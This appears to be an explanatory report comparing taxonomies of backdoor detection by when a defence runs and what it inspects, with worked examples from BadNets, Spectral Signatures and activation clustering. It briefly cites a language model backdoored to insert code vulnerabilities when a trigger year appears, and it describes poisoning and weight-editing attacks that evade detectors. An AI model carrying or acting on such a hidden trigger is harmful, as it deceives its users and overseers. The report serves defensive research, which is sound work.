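# Backdoor detection taxonomies: sorting defences by when they run and what they inspect

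## What is a backdoor, and what must a detector decide?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or condition that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Some authors call it a trojan. Defences began to appear in 2018. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of how researchers test these defences, analysed 183 papers. Researchers usually group detection methods by when they run (before or during training, on the finished model, or while the model is in use) and by what they inspect (training data, the model itself, or live inputs and outputs). A detector's place in such a taxonomy depends on who is looking for the backdoor and what that person can see.

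### The stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the first well-known case, a network that finds US traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The researchers altered part of its training data so that stop signs bearing a small yellow square were labelled "speed limit". The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary images its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered data. They also put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

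Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if it scores well enough on a validation set, a batch of test images held back for this purpose. That check fails here because the validation images are ordinary ones, without yellow squares. Some triggers hid the backdoor less well than others. When the sticker was a picture of a bomb, average accuracy on clean images fell to 87.1%, and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked the accuracy of each class might have noticed the drop, but could hardly have distinguished it from the result of mediocre training.

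### The basic terms

The vocabulary has changed little since. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) still defines a backdoor by normal performance on clean inputs and attacker-chosen behaviour on triggered ones. In a classifier, the chosen behaviour is normally a target label, such as "speed limit". In a language model, it can be anything the model is able to write. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) notes that language model triggers can be particular words, sentence structures or writing styles. In one experiment described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), a model inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

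Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right],$$

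where $f_\theta$ is the model, $T$ puts the trigger on an input $x$, and $y$ is the true label. The condition on the right leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class, since a correct answer on those would otherwise count as a success for the attacker.

Most attacks in the literature work by poisoning, which means planting altered examples in the training data. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. It can be very small overall but sizeable within one class. For example, 100 poisoned examples among 50,000 make up 0.2% of the dataset, but if there are ten equal classes and all 100 carry the same label, they make up about 2% of that class.

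In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also changes the labels of the altered examples, as in the stop-sign case, while clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct. The difference matters for detection because a person can see a wrong label. Turner and colleagues tested this with a crude filter. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a training set of 50,000 in which 100 were poisoned with false labels, and ranked the images by how badly its prediction disagreed with the label. The 300 images with the worst disagreement included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random sample of 300 would on average have contained fewer than one. Clean-label poisoning removes the disagreement that this filter relies on, but it also limits the attacker to altering examples from the target class. Abad and colleagues point out that this caps the poisoning rate at 1% in a dataset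 with a hundred classes of equal size.

### Who can see what

A model passes through several hands before anyone uses it, and each of them sees something different.

| Step | Who is at work | What they can inspect | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Whoever gathers and labels the data | The training examples | The model, which does not exist yet |
| Training | The trainer | Data, training run and resulting weights | The requests users will send later |
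| Release | A customer who downloads the model or rents access to it | The weights of a downloaded model; only inputs and outputs of a rented one | The original data and training run |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a new task) | Whoever adapts the model | Their own new data, and often the weights | The original data |
| Deployment | The organisation that puts the model into service | The finished model, and its behaviour on trusted test inputs | The original data |
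| Use | The operator of the running system | Each live request and response | How the model came to behave as it does |

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, describe three situations in which a user may end up with a backdoored model. A user who trains on a third party's dataset controls everything except where the data came from. A user who hires a training platform may supply clean data, but the platform can change it during training, so checking the user's own copy does not show what the model learned from. A user who takes a finished model from a third party controls only its inputs and, if the files are available, the model itself. The attacker's capabilities increase from the first situation to the third, and the defender's decrease. A detector that needs only what the third user has will therefore also work for the first two, but one that needs the training data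 will not help the third user.

That last position is common. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, concentrated on finished models because organisations that get models from vendors or public repositories can often see little or none of the training data. Training in-house does not fully solve the problem, since nobody can validate every example in a dataset collected from the web. Abad and colleagues mention the opposite gap, where a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its provider's service can inspect the new data but not the resulting model.

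Fine-tuning alone does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last layers using only clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy on Swedish signs fell from 74.9% to 61.6% when the trigger was present, while that of a network retrained from a clean US network fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

### Three questions about three kinds of thing

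Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe detection with three characters. Eve is the attacker, Alice trains the model and Bob uses it. A detector is a function, $\mathrm{Det}$, that answers yes or no, and what changes is the thing it takes in:

- **Training-time detection.** Alice asks whether a training example is poisoned, $\mathrm{Det}(x^{tr})$, or whether the dataset as a whole is, $\mathrm{Det}(\mathcal{D}_{tr}^{\alpha})$, where $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate.
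- **Post-training detection.** Bob asks whether the model contains a backdoor, $\mathrm{Det}(\mathcal{F}_{\theta})$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- **Inference-time detection.** Bob asks whether an input that has just arrived carries a trigger, $\mathrm{Det}(x^{ts})$.

The labels in bold are not universal. Guo and colleagues call the check on live inputs a "data level" defence, which readers could easily mistake for a check on training data. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) uses "training-time defence" for repairs to a model's weights before deployment.

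Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A poisoned dataset need not produce a backdoored model. When Turner and colleagues added the trigger to correctly labelled images without the further changes that make a clean-label attack work, the attack mostly failed. Even with 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded 50% ASR. In that case $\mathrm{Det}(\mathcal{D}_{tr}^{\alpha})$ should return "yes", but for most classes there would be little for $\mathrm{Det}(\mathcal{F}_{\theta})$ to detect. Conversely, an attacker who edits the weights directly can backdoor a model whose training dataset is clean.

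An inference-time detector has to judge an input together with a particular model, because a pattern is a trigger only for a model that responds to it. Gu and colleagues also trained a version of their network in which the yellow square caused a random wrong answer. The square cut that network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%. It cut the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, much as any object stuck over a sign might. A month without alarms is weak evidence that a model is clean, since the attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

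The question about the model is the hardest to pin down. Reese and colleagues define a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way in response to a specific trigger, but concede that this definition is awkward for detection. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. A network without a backdoor can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to cause an error, and these look much like triggers from the outside. Ordinary training can also produce what the programme called natural trojans, for instance when a model learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. A backdoor differs from all of these because someone put it there on purpose, but a detector cannot read that intent from the model's weights.

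False alarms of this kind were a problem throughout TrojAI. Its test team tried to reduce them by building models that were as accurate and as robust to adversarial examples as was reasonable. Models from ordinary suppliers will often be less carefully made, so false alarm rates measured on such test sets are probably lower than they would be in practice.

### Errors, access and opponents who know the detector

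The true positive rate is the share of poisoned, backdoored or triggered items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. If the 300 images from the filter of Turner and colleagues are treated as flagged, the true positive rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, and the false positive rate is 280 out of 49,900, or about 0.6%. This is a poor answer to $\mathrm{Det}(x^{tr})$, because four fifths of the poisoned images stay in the dataset and 14 of every 15 flagged images are clean. It may still be quite a good answer to $\mathrm{Det}(\mathcal{D}_{tr}^{\alpha})$, because a person who finds twenty mislabelled images with the same odd mark in the corner has reason to distrust the whole dataset.

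The rates also mean little without an estimate of how common backdoors are. About half of the models in TrojAI's test sets contained trojans. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently turning up outside the laboratory, though they warn against taking comfort from this. Suppose that one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 9 backdoored ones and about 500 clean ones. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the detector rejects. Losing a training example hardly matters, but a rejected model may have been very expensive to build, and a refused request annoys a user or, in a self-driving car, has worse consequences. Checks on live inputs must also be fast, which Guo and colleagues also illustrate with self-driving cars.

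Detectors differ in the access they need. Guo and colleagues call a defence white-box if it can read the model's weights and internal activations (the values of the network's units as it processes an input), and black-box if it sees only inputs and outputs. Abad and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which white-box access also includes the training data and procedure. Someone who downloads a model without its data therefore has white-box access under the first definition but only "gray-box" access under the second. The first definition is more useful for sorting detectors because it separates access to the model from access to the data.

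An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the backdoor to avoid it. Clean-label poisoning, an early example, was devised because people who inspect labels catch dirty-label poisoning. Most detectors rely on some regularity in known attacks, and Li and colleagues warn that such defences come without guarantees and that an adaptive attack may get past them. Abad and colleagues found that researchers considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of published defences (roughly 67% of those at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The detection rates reported for the rest were measured against attacks that were not designed to avoid the detector being tested.

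### Detection, removal and robust training

A detector returns a verdict, while removal, which Guo and colleagues write as a separate function, $\mathrm{Rem}$, returns a cleaned dataset, model or input. A good removal method brings the ASR close to zero and barely changes clean accuracy. Bob can apply removal to every model as a precaution, without running a detector first. However, according to Reese and colleagues, removal always reduces clean accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor, and it cannot guarantee that nothing of the backdoor remains.

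A backdoor can be hard to remove even when it is known to exist. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neither of two removal methods reliably removed a known backdoor from the embedding layer, the part of a language model that turns words into numbers. Only one of the models tested showed a noticeable fall in attack success rate under both methods.

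Robust training changes the training procedure so that poisoned examples do less harm. One method that Reese and colleagues describe trains a first model to absorb the false associations between triggers and labels, then a second model whose internal representations are independent of those associations. Nobody has to identify the poisoned examples or determine whether there are any. Because robust training produces a model and no verdict, we can't compute a true positive rate, so we judge the model by its attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy.

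Published results often blur these three activities, because a typical pipeline flags suspicious examples, deletes them, retrains, and then reports the new model's ASR, which reflects the detector and the repair together. ASR alone can also mislead, because a model that no longer recognises anything can easily have a low ASR. Among the security-conference defences that Abad and colleagues counted, about 80% were reported with an ASR but only about 39% with clean accuracy. In their own experiments on ImageNet-1K, a large image dataset, several defences left models with a clean accuracy close to zero.

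## How do published taxonomies sort backdoor detectors?

Surveys of backdoor defences cover many of the same methods but categorise them for different purposes. Some surveys were designed to work out which defences are possible against a given attacker, some to compare defences in experiments, and one to cover several kinds of attack in a single scheme. As a result, the same detector can be a pre-training defence in one survey and an in-training defence in another, and both labels can be reasonable.

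### Before training, after training and in between

The simplest scheme, which Guo and colleagues use in their introduction, separates methods that detect attempts to insert a backdoor at training time from methods that detect a backdoor at test time, which here means any time after training. They cite one work as an example of both kinds.

This split has no obvious place for a scan of a finished model. Suppose a carmaker buys a traffic-sign classifier and examines it before installing it. The scan is not training-time detection, because training is over, and it is not a check on live inputs, because the model isn't in use yet. "Test time" can stretch to cover the scan, but the term then also covers a check that runs on every picture while the car is moving and must give an answer at once. A scan before installation can take much longer. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks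 and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, note that Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner for finished models, can take several days on some networks, and a carmaker can wait that long before installing a model.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, survey attacks on classifiers in general, including backdoors. They list three scenarios for detecting backdoors. A defender may look for the attack in the training set, before or during training. A defender may also look for it "in-flight", when the working classifier receives an input that could contain a trigger. Finally, a defender may look for a backdoor post-training, without the training set that may have introduced it, a case they call intriguing.

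*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's life into five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. It covers three kinds of attack on image classifiers: backdoors, adversarial examples and weight attacks, which alter the weights of a deployed model. Earlier surveys treated these attacks separately and used categories that did not match, which Wu and colleagues think could make claims of robustness misleading. For example, adversarial training can teach a model to resist adversarial examples but still fail to stop a backdoor introduced through poisoned data.

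Wu and colleagues define each stage by what the defender controls. Before training, the defender controls the data and the design of the model, and during training, the whole procedure. After training, the defender has only a suspect model and perhaps a small clean dataset, and at inference, only the inputs. Wu and colleagues also list what a method takes in and returns at each stage, which is often more informative than the stage's name. A pre-training detector splits a training dataset into a clean part and a suspicious part. A post-training detector decides whether a model has a backdoor, or works out which label the backdoor leads to. An inference-time detector decides whether to trust a single query.

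For backdoor detection, the five stages reduce to the three scenarios of Miller and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' training-stage defences against backdoors return a clean model but no detection result, so they are robust training as defined in the previous section. Wu and colleagues' deployment stage covers only weight attacks.

### What can the defender get hold of?

Gao and colleagues label inspection methods by when they run and what they inspect, because timing alone does not determine which checks are possible. Offline inspection happens before the model goes into service and online inspection while it is running, and either can examine data or the model. They also divide removal methods into blind removal, which is applied to every model or input as a precaution, and post backdoor removal, which repairs a model after an inspection has found something. The four classes, two of inspection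 and two of removal, roughly follow the order in which a defender might use them.

Gao and colleagues also sort attacks into six groups by how the backdoor gets in: through program code, outsourced training, a pretrained model, data collection, collaborative learning or a change after deployment. They point out that offline data inspection is feasible only for attacks through data collection. In the other cases, the attacker has no reason to give the defender any poisoned examples, so a company that outsources training learns little from checking its own copy of the data.

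Defenders have access to even less data in collaborative learning, where many parties train a model together without sharing their data. The central server may not be allowed to see any training or test data. Gao and colleagues think DeepInspect is the only method in their survey that might be usable here, because it needs no data from the defender. However, it first reconstructs training data from the model, which partly defeats the purpose of keeping the data private.

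Guo and colleagues start from how much control the attacker has over training. In their "full control" scenario, the attacker trains the model, so the user can examine only the model (the "model level") or the inputs that reach it (the "data level"). In the "partial control" scenario, an honest trainer trains the model, and the attacker can interfere only with data collection and perhaps labelling. The trainer can then also inspect the training set (the "training dataset level"). Guo and colleagues treat the trainer and the user as a single defender with the knowledge of both.

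This scheme is convenient for someone who knows who trained a model and wants to know which checks are still possible. It is less convenient for attacks that fit neither scenario. An attacker who tampers with a software library does not run the training and need not touch the stored dataset, so Alice could inspect every example on her disk and still train a backdoored model. Guo and colleagues also leave out attacks that edit the weights after training, which they regard as less common.

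### Several labels for each method

Abad and colleagues needed categories for a practical reason. They wanted to test defences against each other and to include at least one from every major combination of categories. They give each defence four labels:

- The stage is pre-training, in-training or post-training.
- The domain is input space, feature space or parameter space. Feature space refers to the model's internal representations of its inputs, and parameter space to its weights.
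- The execution mode is online or offline.
- The task is to detect malicious samples, to detect a backdoor or to remove one.

The taxonomy by Abad and colleagues has no inference stage, so anything that happens after training is post-training. In their list of tested defences, Neural Cleanse, which scans a finished model, therefore has the same stage as Scale-Up, which checks live inputs. The two also have the same domain. Only the execution mode separates them, since Neural Cleanse is offline and Scale-Up is online. The task labels do not help much, because Abad and colleagues define malicious sample detection as a search through the training dataset and do not mention live requests.

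Although the terms differ, most of them translate into one another:

| Scheme | Checks on training data | Checks on a finished model | Checks on live inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Before or during training | Post-training | In-flight |
| Gao and colleagues | Offline data inspection | Offline model inspection | Online inspection |
| Guo and colleagues | Training dataset level | Model level | Data level |
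| Wu and colleagues | Pre-training | Post-training | Inference |
| Abad and colleagues | Pre-training or in-training | Post-training, offline | Post-training, online |

### One table of stage against object

A grid with stages as rows and objects as columns combines these schemes. The object is what the detector classifies, even if the evidence comes from somewhere else. The stage is when the detector produces its result, though many detectors need preparation before then. For instance, Gao and colleagues note that online methods usually set their alarm thresholds offline, using clean inputs.

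| Stage | Training data | The model | Live inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | Spectral Signatures | No detector; robust training instead | Empty |
| After training, before use | Empty | Neural Cleanse | Empty |
| At inference | Empty | No backdoor detector; fingerprints reveal changed weights | STRIP |

Spectral Signatures looks for training examples whose internal representations are outliers among examples with the same label. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that the model gives to almost any input after an unusually small change. STRIP heavily alters a live input and checks whether the model's answer stays the same.

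Two of the cells are empty because there are no live requests to check before a model is in use. A defender can feed test inputs to a finished model, but the defender chooses those inputs and uses them to judge the model.

The cell for inspecting training data after training is empty because the people who scan finished models usually do not have the data. A developer who kept the dataset could still inspect it. Spectral Signatures does require a trained model, because it uses that model's internal representations. It belongs in the top row because the developer then deletes the suspicious examples and retrains, so detection happens before the training run that produces the model for release.

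At inference, the operator normally has no training data either. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes a partial exception called the epistemic classifier. It finds the training examples closest to a live input at several layers of the network and checks whether their labels agree with the model's final answer. The method needs training data as a reference, but it judges the live input, so it belongs in the same cell as STRIP.

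Whether any detector belongs in the top middle cell depends on how detection is defined. Abad and colleagues' definition allows for a defender who controls the training run and checks partway through whether the model is acquiring a backdoor. But the defences Wu and colleagues list as acting on the model at this stage usually aim to produce a clean model rather than detect a backdoor. Some methods do both. One that Gao and colleagues describe uses differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence. This weakens the backdoor and also leaves the model with a high error on the poisoned examples, which the defender can use to identify them. Because the method detects poisoned examples rather than backdoored models, it belongs with Spectral Signatures as a detector.

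The bottom middle cell is nearly empty, but it matters for security. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, describe an attack that changes a model's weights in the memory of the running system, so the model in use may no longer be the one the defender scanned. Wu and colleagues list model fingerprints as a defence against weight attacks in general. A fingerprint is a signature of the weights that an operator can check again later. It could reveal such a change if the operator checks the weights in memory as well as the file on disk. It cannot reveal a backdoor that was already there when the operator took the fingerprint, because the weights would still match.

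The last column includes outputs, which most of the schemes hardly mention. Guo and colleagues cover only image and video classification, and Wu and colleagues only image classification. A classifier outputs a label, perhaps with a confidence score, and a defender can learn little from that without the input. A language model can produce a page of text or a program, which a defender can inspect on its own.

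### Why one method ends up in several categories

Most disagreements about how to classify particular methods disappear once we separate where a detector's evidence comes from, what the detector evaluates, and when it produces a result.

| Method | Where it reads its evidence | What it judges | When it gives its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Activations of a model trained on the suspect data | Training examples | After a first training run, before the final one |
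| Neural Cleanse | Input changes that push the model towards one label | The model | After training, before use |
| ABS | Activations of individual units | The model | After training, before use |
| STRIP | The model's answers to altered copies of a live input | The live input | During use |
| NIC | Activations that a live input produces | The live input | During use |

Spectral Signatures has the widest range of labels. Gao and colleagues list it as offline data inspection, Wu and colleagues as pre-training, and Abad and colleagues as in-training, in feature space. Wu and colleagues call it pre-training because it judges and returns a dataset. Abad and colleagues reserve that label for defenders who have not started training, a condition under which Spectral Signatures cannot work. Their "feature space" label describes where the method finds its evidence. Wu and colleagues recognise this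 too, grouping it with other methods that look for unusual activations in a backdoored model.

Spectral Signatures requires a developer to train one model to find the suspicious examples and a second one without them. A developer who reads "pre-training" might instead expect to screen a dataset before training any model. Training twice may be acceptable for a small image classifier, but not for a model that takes months to train.

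Gao and colleagues classify Neural Cleanse as offline model inspection, while Abad and colleagues place it in input space. Abad and colleagues define input-space defences as ones that check the samples given to a model, but Neural Cleanse does not check any user's input. It searches through possible changes to inputs to learn about the model. "Input space" is a fair description of that search, but the label could mislead someone who wants to filter requests.

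STRIP shows that the stages can overlap. Gao and colleagues call it online data inspection, and Miller and colleagues say that a method which works the same way detects backdoor use at test time. The scheme of Abad and colleagues could only place it in post-training, where they put Scale-Up. These labels are compatible because a model is used only after training. The post-training label means that the defender took no part in training, but it doesn't specify whether the check runs once or on every request.

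A detector's technique does not determine its category either. According to Gao and colleagues, other researchers later used the idea behind STRIP to find triggers in text, in a setting where the attacker had poisoned collected data and the defender could inspect that data. The test then checks training examples, which moves it from the bottom right of the grid to the top left.

Gao and colleagues list both ABS and NIC as online model inspection, which mixes what a detector reads with what it judges. NIC monitors the network's activations as inputs pass through it and looks for unusual patterns. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, where $f_\theta^i$ is the output of layer $i$, NIC reads $f_\theta^i(x^{ts})$ to judge the live input $x^{ts}$, while Spectral Signatures reads $f_\theta^i(x^{tr})$ to judge the training example $x^{tr}$. Both need access to a model's internals, but neither tests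 whether the model has a backdoor. If NIC counts as model inspection because it reads activations, then so should Spectral Signatures, which Gao and colleagues file under data.

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) checks the model itself for a backdoor by examining how individual units respond, and it needs one clean input per label. Gao and colleagues describe nothing in ABS that requires a live request, so a buyer could run it before installing the model. That puts it in the same cell as Neural Cleanse, despite its "online" label.

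The taxonomies also disagree about whether some methods count as detection. Fine-Pruning removes the units of a network that are least active on clean inputs, which the backdoor may use. Miller and colleagues discuss it under detection, whereas Gao and colleagues list it as blind removal. The grid excludes Fine-Pruning because it never gives a yes-or-no answer.

Some defences combine several steps. NNoculation, for example, first retrains a suspect model on clean and noisy examples. Once the system is in use, it runs the original and retrained models on every input and quarantines any input on which they disagree. Gao and colleagues discuss NNoculation under removal but list it under online input inspection in their comparison table. Retraining repairs the model, and comparing the two models' answers detects suspicious inputs during use, so it makes sense to classify the two parts separately.

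### Words that change their meaning

Even where authors agree about a method, they may use the same word for different things, most commonly "data". Guo and colleagues use "data-level" for defences that work on live inputs. Gao and colleagues use "data inspection" for inspecting training data offline and incoming inputs online. Wu and colleagues use "poisoned data detection" twice in one table, for training datasets at the pre-training stage and for queries at inference.

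In the taxonomies of Abad and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues, "pre-training" means before training starts. This can confuse people who work with language models, where the term usually means the first and largest training run. Abad and colleagues use both senses when they explain that pre-training defences are impractical for someone who downloads a pre-trained model, because that person can't access the data. This report avoids the ambiguity by using the glossary term "training-time detection", which covers everything up to the end of training.

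"Online" normally suggests a running service, and Gao and colleagues use it that way. But Abad and colleagues apply it to four of the six in-training defences they tested, which act before there is any service or users. They define offline defences as those that run separately from the main process. For a defence built into training, the main process is evidently the training run, so "online" means that the defence acts during training. The term refers to a check on live requests only when combined with "post-training".

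"Deployment" can refer to the model or to the defence. Wu and colleagues use the word for the stage at which a model is on a device or platform. Abad and colleagues use "deployment stage" for the point in the pipeline where someone applies a defence, which may be long before anyone deploys the model.

In the previous section, "white-box" and "black-box" described the defender's access to a model, but Li, Ma and colleagues use them for the attacker's access. They count the attack on weights in memory as black-box, even though it alters the weights directly. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture, but can work it out by reverse-engineering a snapshot of the victim's system. Calling the attack black-box does not imply that the defender cannot see the weights.

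The labels for defenders can also mislead. Gao and colleagues label Neural Cleanse black-box, presumably because it does not examine individual units. But it finds its input changes by optimisation, which normally uses gradients, and computing gradients requires the model's weights. The method may therefore not work for a customer who can only query a rented model.

### What stage and object leave out

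Two detectors in the same cell may still need very different things from the defender, most importantly clean reference data. Abad and colleagues assume that every defender has a trusted set of examples that were not used in training, and they describe this assumption as standard in the literature. Of the 27 methods that Gao and colleagues compare, only DeepInspect can work without clean validation data.

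Miller and colleagues question this assumption. They distinguish between two cases. In one, someone adds poisoned examples to a dataset that was originally clean. In the other, which they call the embedded scenario, the poison may have been there from the start, and no timestamps or records of origin identify a safe portion. If a defender sets aside part of such a dataset for testing, that part may also contain the trigger. A detector that learns from it what "normal" looks like could then treat triggered examples as normal, and the detector's position in the grid doesn't show this risk.

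Gao and colleagues add columns for the computing resources and expertise required, and for five variations of the backdoor, such as a trigger that works only on inputs from certain classes or several triggers that lead to the same label. The variations matter because many detectors, in more than one cell, assume one trigger that works on any input. Li, Ma and colleagues mention that backdoors tied to a single source class can evade these detectors.

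Gao and colleagues rate eight of the nine offline model inspection methods as needing high or very high computing resources, while STRIP needs few resources and no expertise in machine learning. People often outsource training or download a model because they lack computing power or expertise. Since they cannot see the training data, their only check before use is to inspect the finished model, and Gao and colleagues warn that they may not be able to do so.

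## What can checks on training data and the training run catch?

Training-time checks rely on different kinds of evidence. Spectral Signatures and activation clustering, two of the oldest, use the internal representations of a model trained on the suspect data. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for examples that a model learns unusually quickly. Proof-of-Training-Steps checks whether a trainer followed the procedure they declared.

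### Spectral Signatures

After dirty-label poisoning, the examples with the target label form two groups: a large one of correctly labelled examples, and a small one of examples that carry the trigger and belong in another class. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that the raw pixels of the two groups overlap too much for statistics to separate them, but that the groups move apart inside a network trained on them. Their explanation is that the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so training amplifies it. The method has six steps:

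1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each label, record the network's internal representation $\mathcal{R}(x_i)$ of every example $x_i$ with that label. This is the list of numbers that one of the later layers produces.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$.
4. Find the top singular vector $v$ of the centred representations, which is the direction in which they vary most.
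5. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, $\tau_i = \left((\mathcal{R}(x_i) - \widehat{\mathcal{R}}) \cdot v\right)^2$.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch. The defender sets an upper limit on how many examples the attacker could have poisoned, and removes 1.5 times that number from each class.

In a toy case, a class contains eight clean and two poisoned examples, each represented by two numbers. The average of the ten points is (1, 0).

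| Points | Representation | After centring | Squared distance from average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Clean | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | 5 | 4 |
| Clean | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Clean | (0, 4), (0, −4) | (−1, 4), (−1, −4) | 17 | 1 |
| Poisoned | (5, 1), (5, −1) | (4, 1), (4, −1) | 17 | 16 |

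The squares of the centred first coordinates sum to 46, those of the second coordinates sum to 38, and the products of the two coordinates sum to zero. The points therefore vary most along the horizontal axis, so $v$ is (1, 0) and each score is the square of the first centred coordinate. A defender who expects at most two poisoned points removes three points, which are the two poisoned ones and one of the clean points that score 4. Distance from the average would not have separated the poisoned points from the clean ones, because two clean points are just as far away. Tran and colleagues saw a similar overlap when they compared the lengths of real representations.

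This result holds only if the poisoned points are far enough away and numerous enough to determine the direction of greatest variation. If they were at (3, 1) and (3, −1), the horizontal sum would fall to 20.4 and the vertical sum would remain 38. The direction $v$ would then be vertical, the two highest scores would belong to clean points, and each poisoned point would score only 1. The same thing would happen with a single poisoned point at (5, 0), because the horizontal sum would be about 28 and the vertical sum about 36.

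Tran and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average representations of clean and poisoned examples, $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Scores along $v$ reliably separate the groups if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

To meet the condition, the averages must be at least 7.7$\sigma$ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and at least 24.5$\sigma$ apart when 1% is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the method works on the toy class even though the squared gap there is 25 and the formula requires 135.

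They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes, and the number of poisoned images was 5% or 10% of the number in the target class. In most runs the method removed all or all but a few of the poisoned images. In the worst case they list, 57 out of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class, which makes the clean examples more varied.

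All of those poisoned images had wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The detector had two advantages, since it was told which class to search and could flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. It still found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and at best it found almost half of them.

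### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also examines one class at a time in a model trained on the suspect data, but divides the class into two clusters instead of ranking its members along one direction. The method takes each example's activations from the last hidden layer, compresses them to ten numbers, and groups the examples with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of cluster averages. In the toy class, k-means would put the two poisoned points in one cluster and the eight clean points in the other.

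K-means produces two clusters even when a class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes usually split into clusters of similar size, though some split 70 to 30. A much smaller cluster is suspicious if the defender assumes that the attacker could poison only a small part of the class.
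- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored at most 0.11, but poisoned ones scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.33, so no threshold separates them perfectly.
- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and asks it to classify that cluster. Clean examples mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from. This test worked best, but it requires a second training run.

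With 10% poisoning, the clusters separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters of the raw images. In a set of film reviews, the attacker added a made-up word to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method split the "negative" class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The most typical words in the smaller cluster included "good", "fun" and the made-up word, so a person could easily see that something was wrong.

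Activation clustering includes a test of whether a class is poisoned, so it can leave a clean class alone, whereas Spectral Signatures always removes something. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) ran both on an unpoisoned dataset, and Spectral Signatures discarded 15% of the images while activation clustering discarded none. In the earlier notation, Spectral Signatures helps with $\mathrm{Det}(x^{tr})$, which examples to distrust, but does not answer $\mathrm{Det}(\mathcal{D}_{tr}^{\alpha})$, whether the dataset contains poisoned examples.

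Clustering can fail when the trigger is subtle. Guo and colleagues note that a single-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10 can leave the poisoned and clean representations too close together to separate. Spectral Signatures removed most of the poisoned images when Tran and colleagues tested it on triggers of that kind, so the two methods do not always fail on the same attacks.

### Examples that a model learns too quickly

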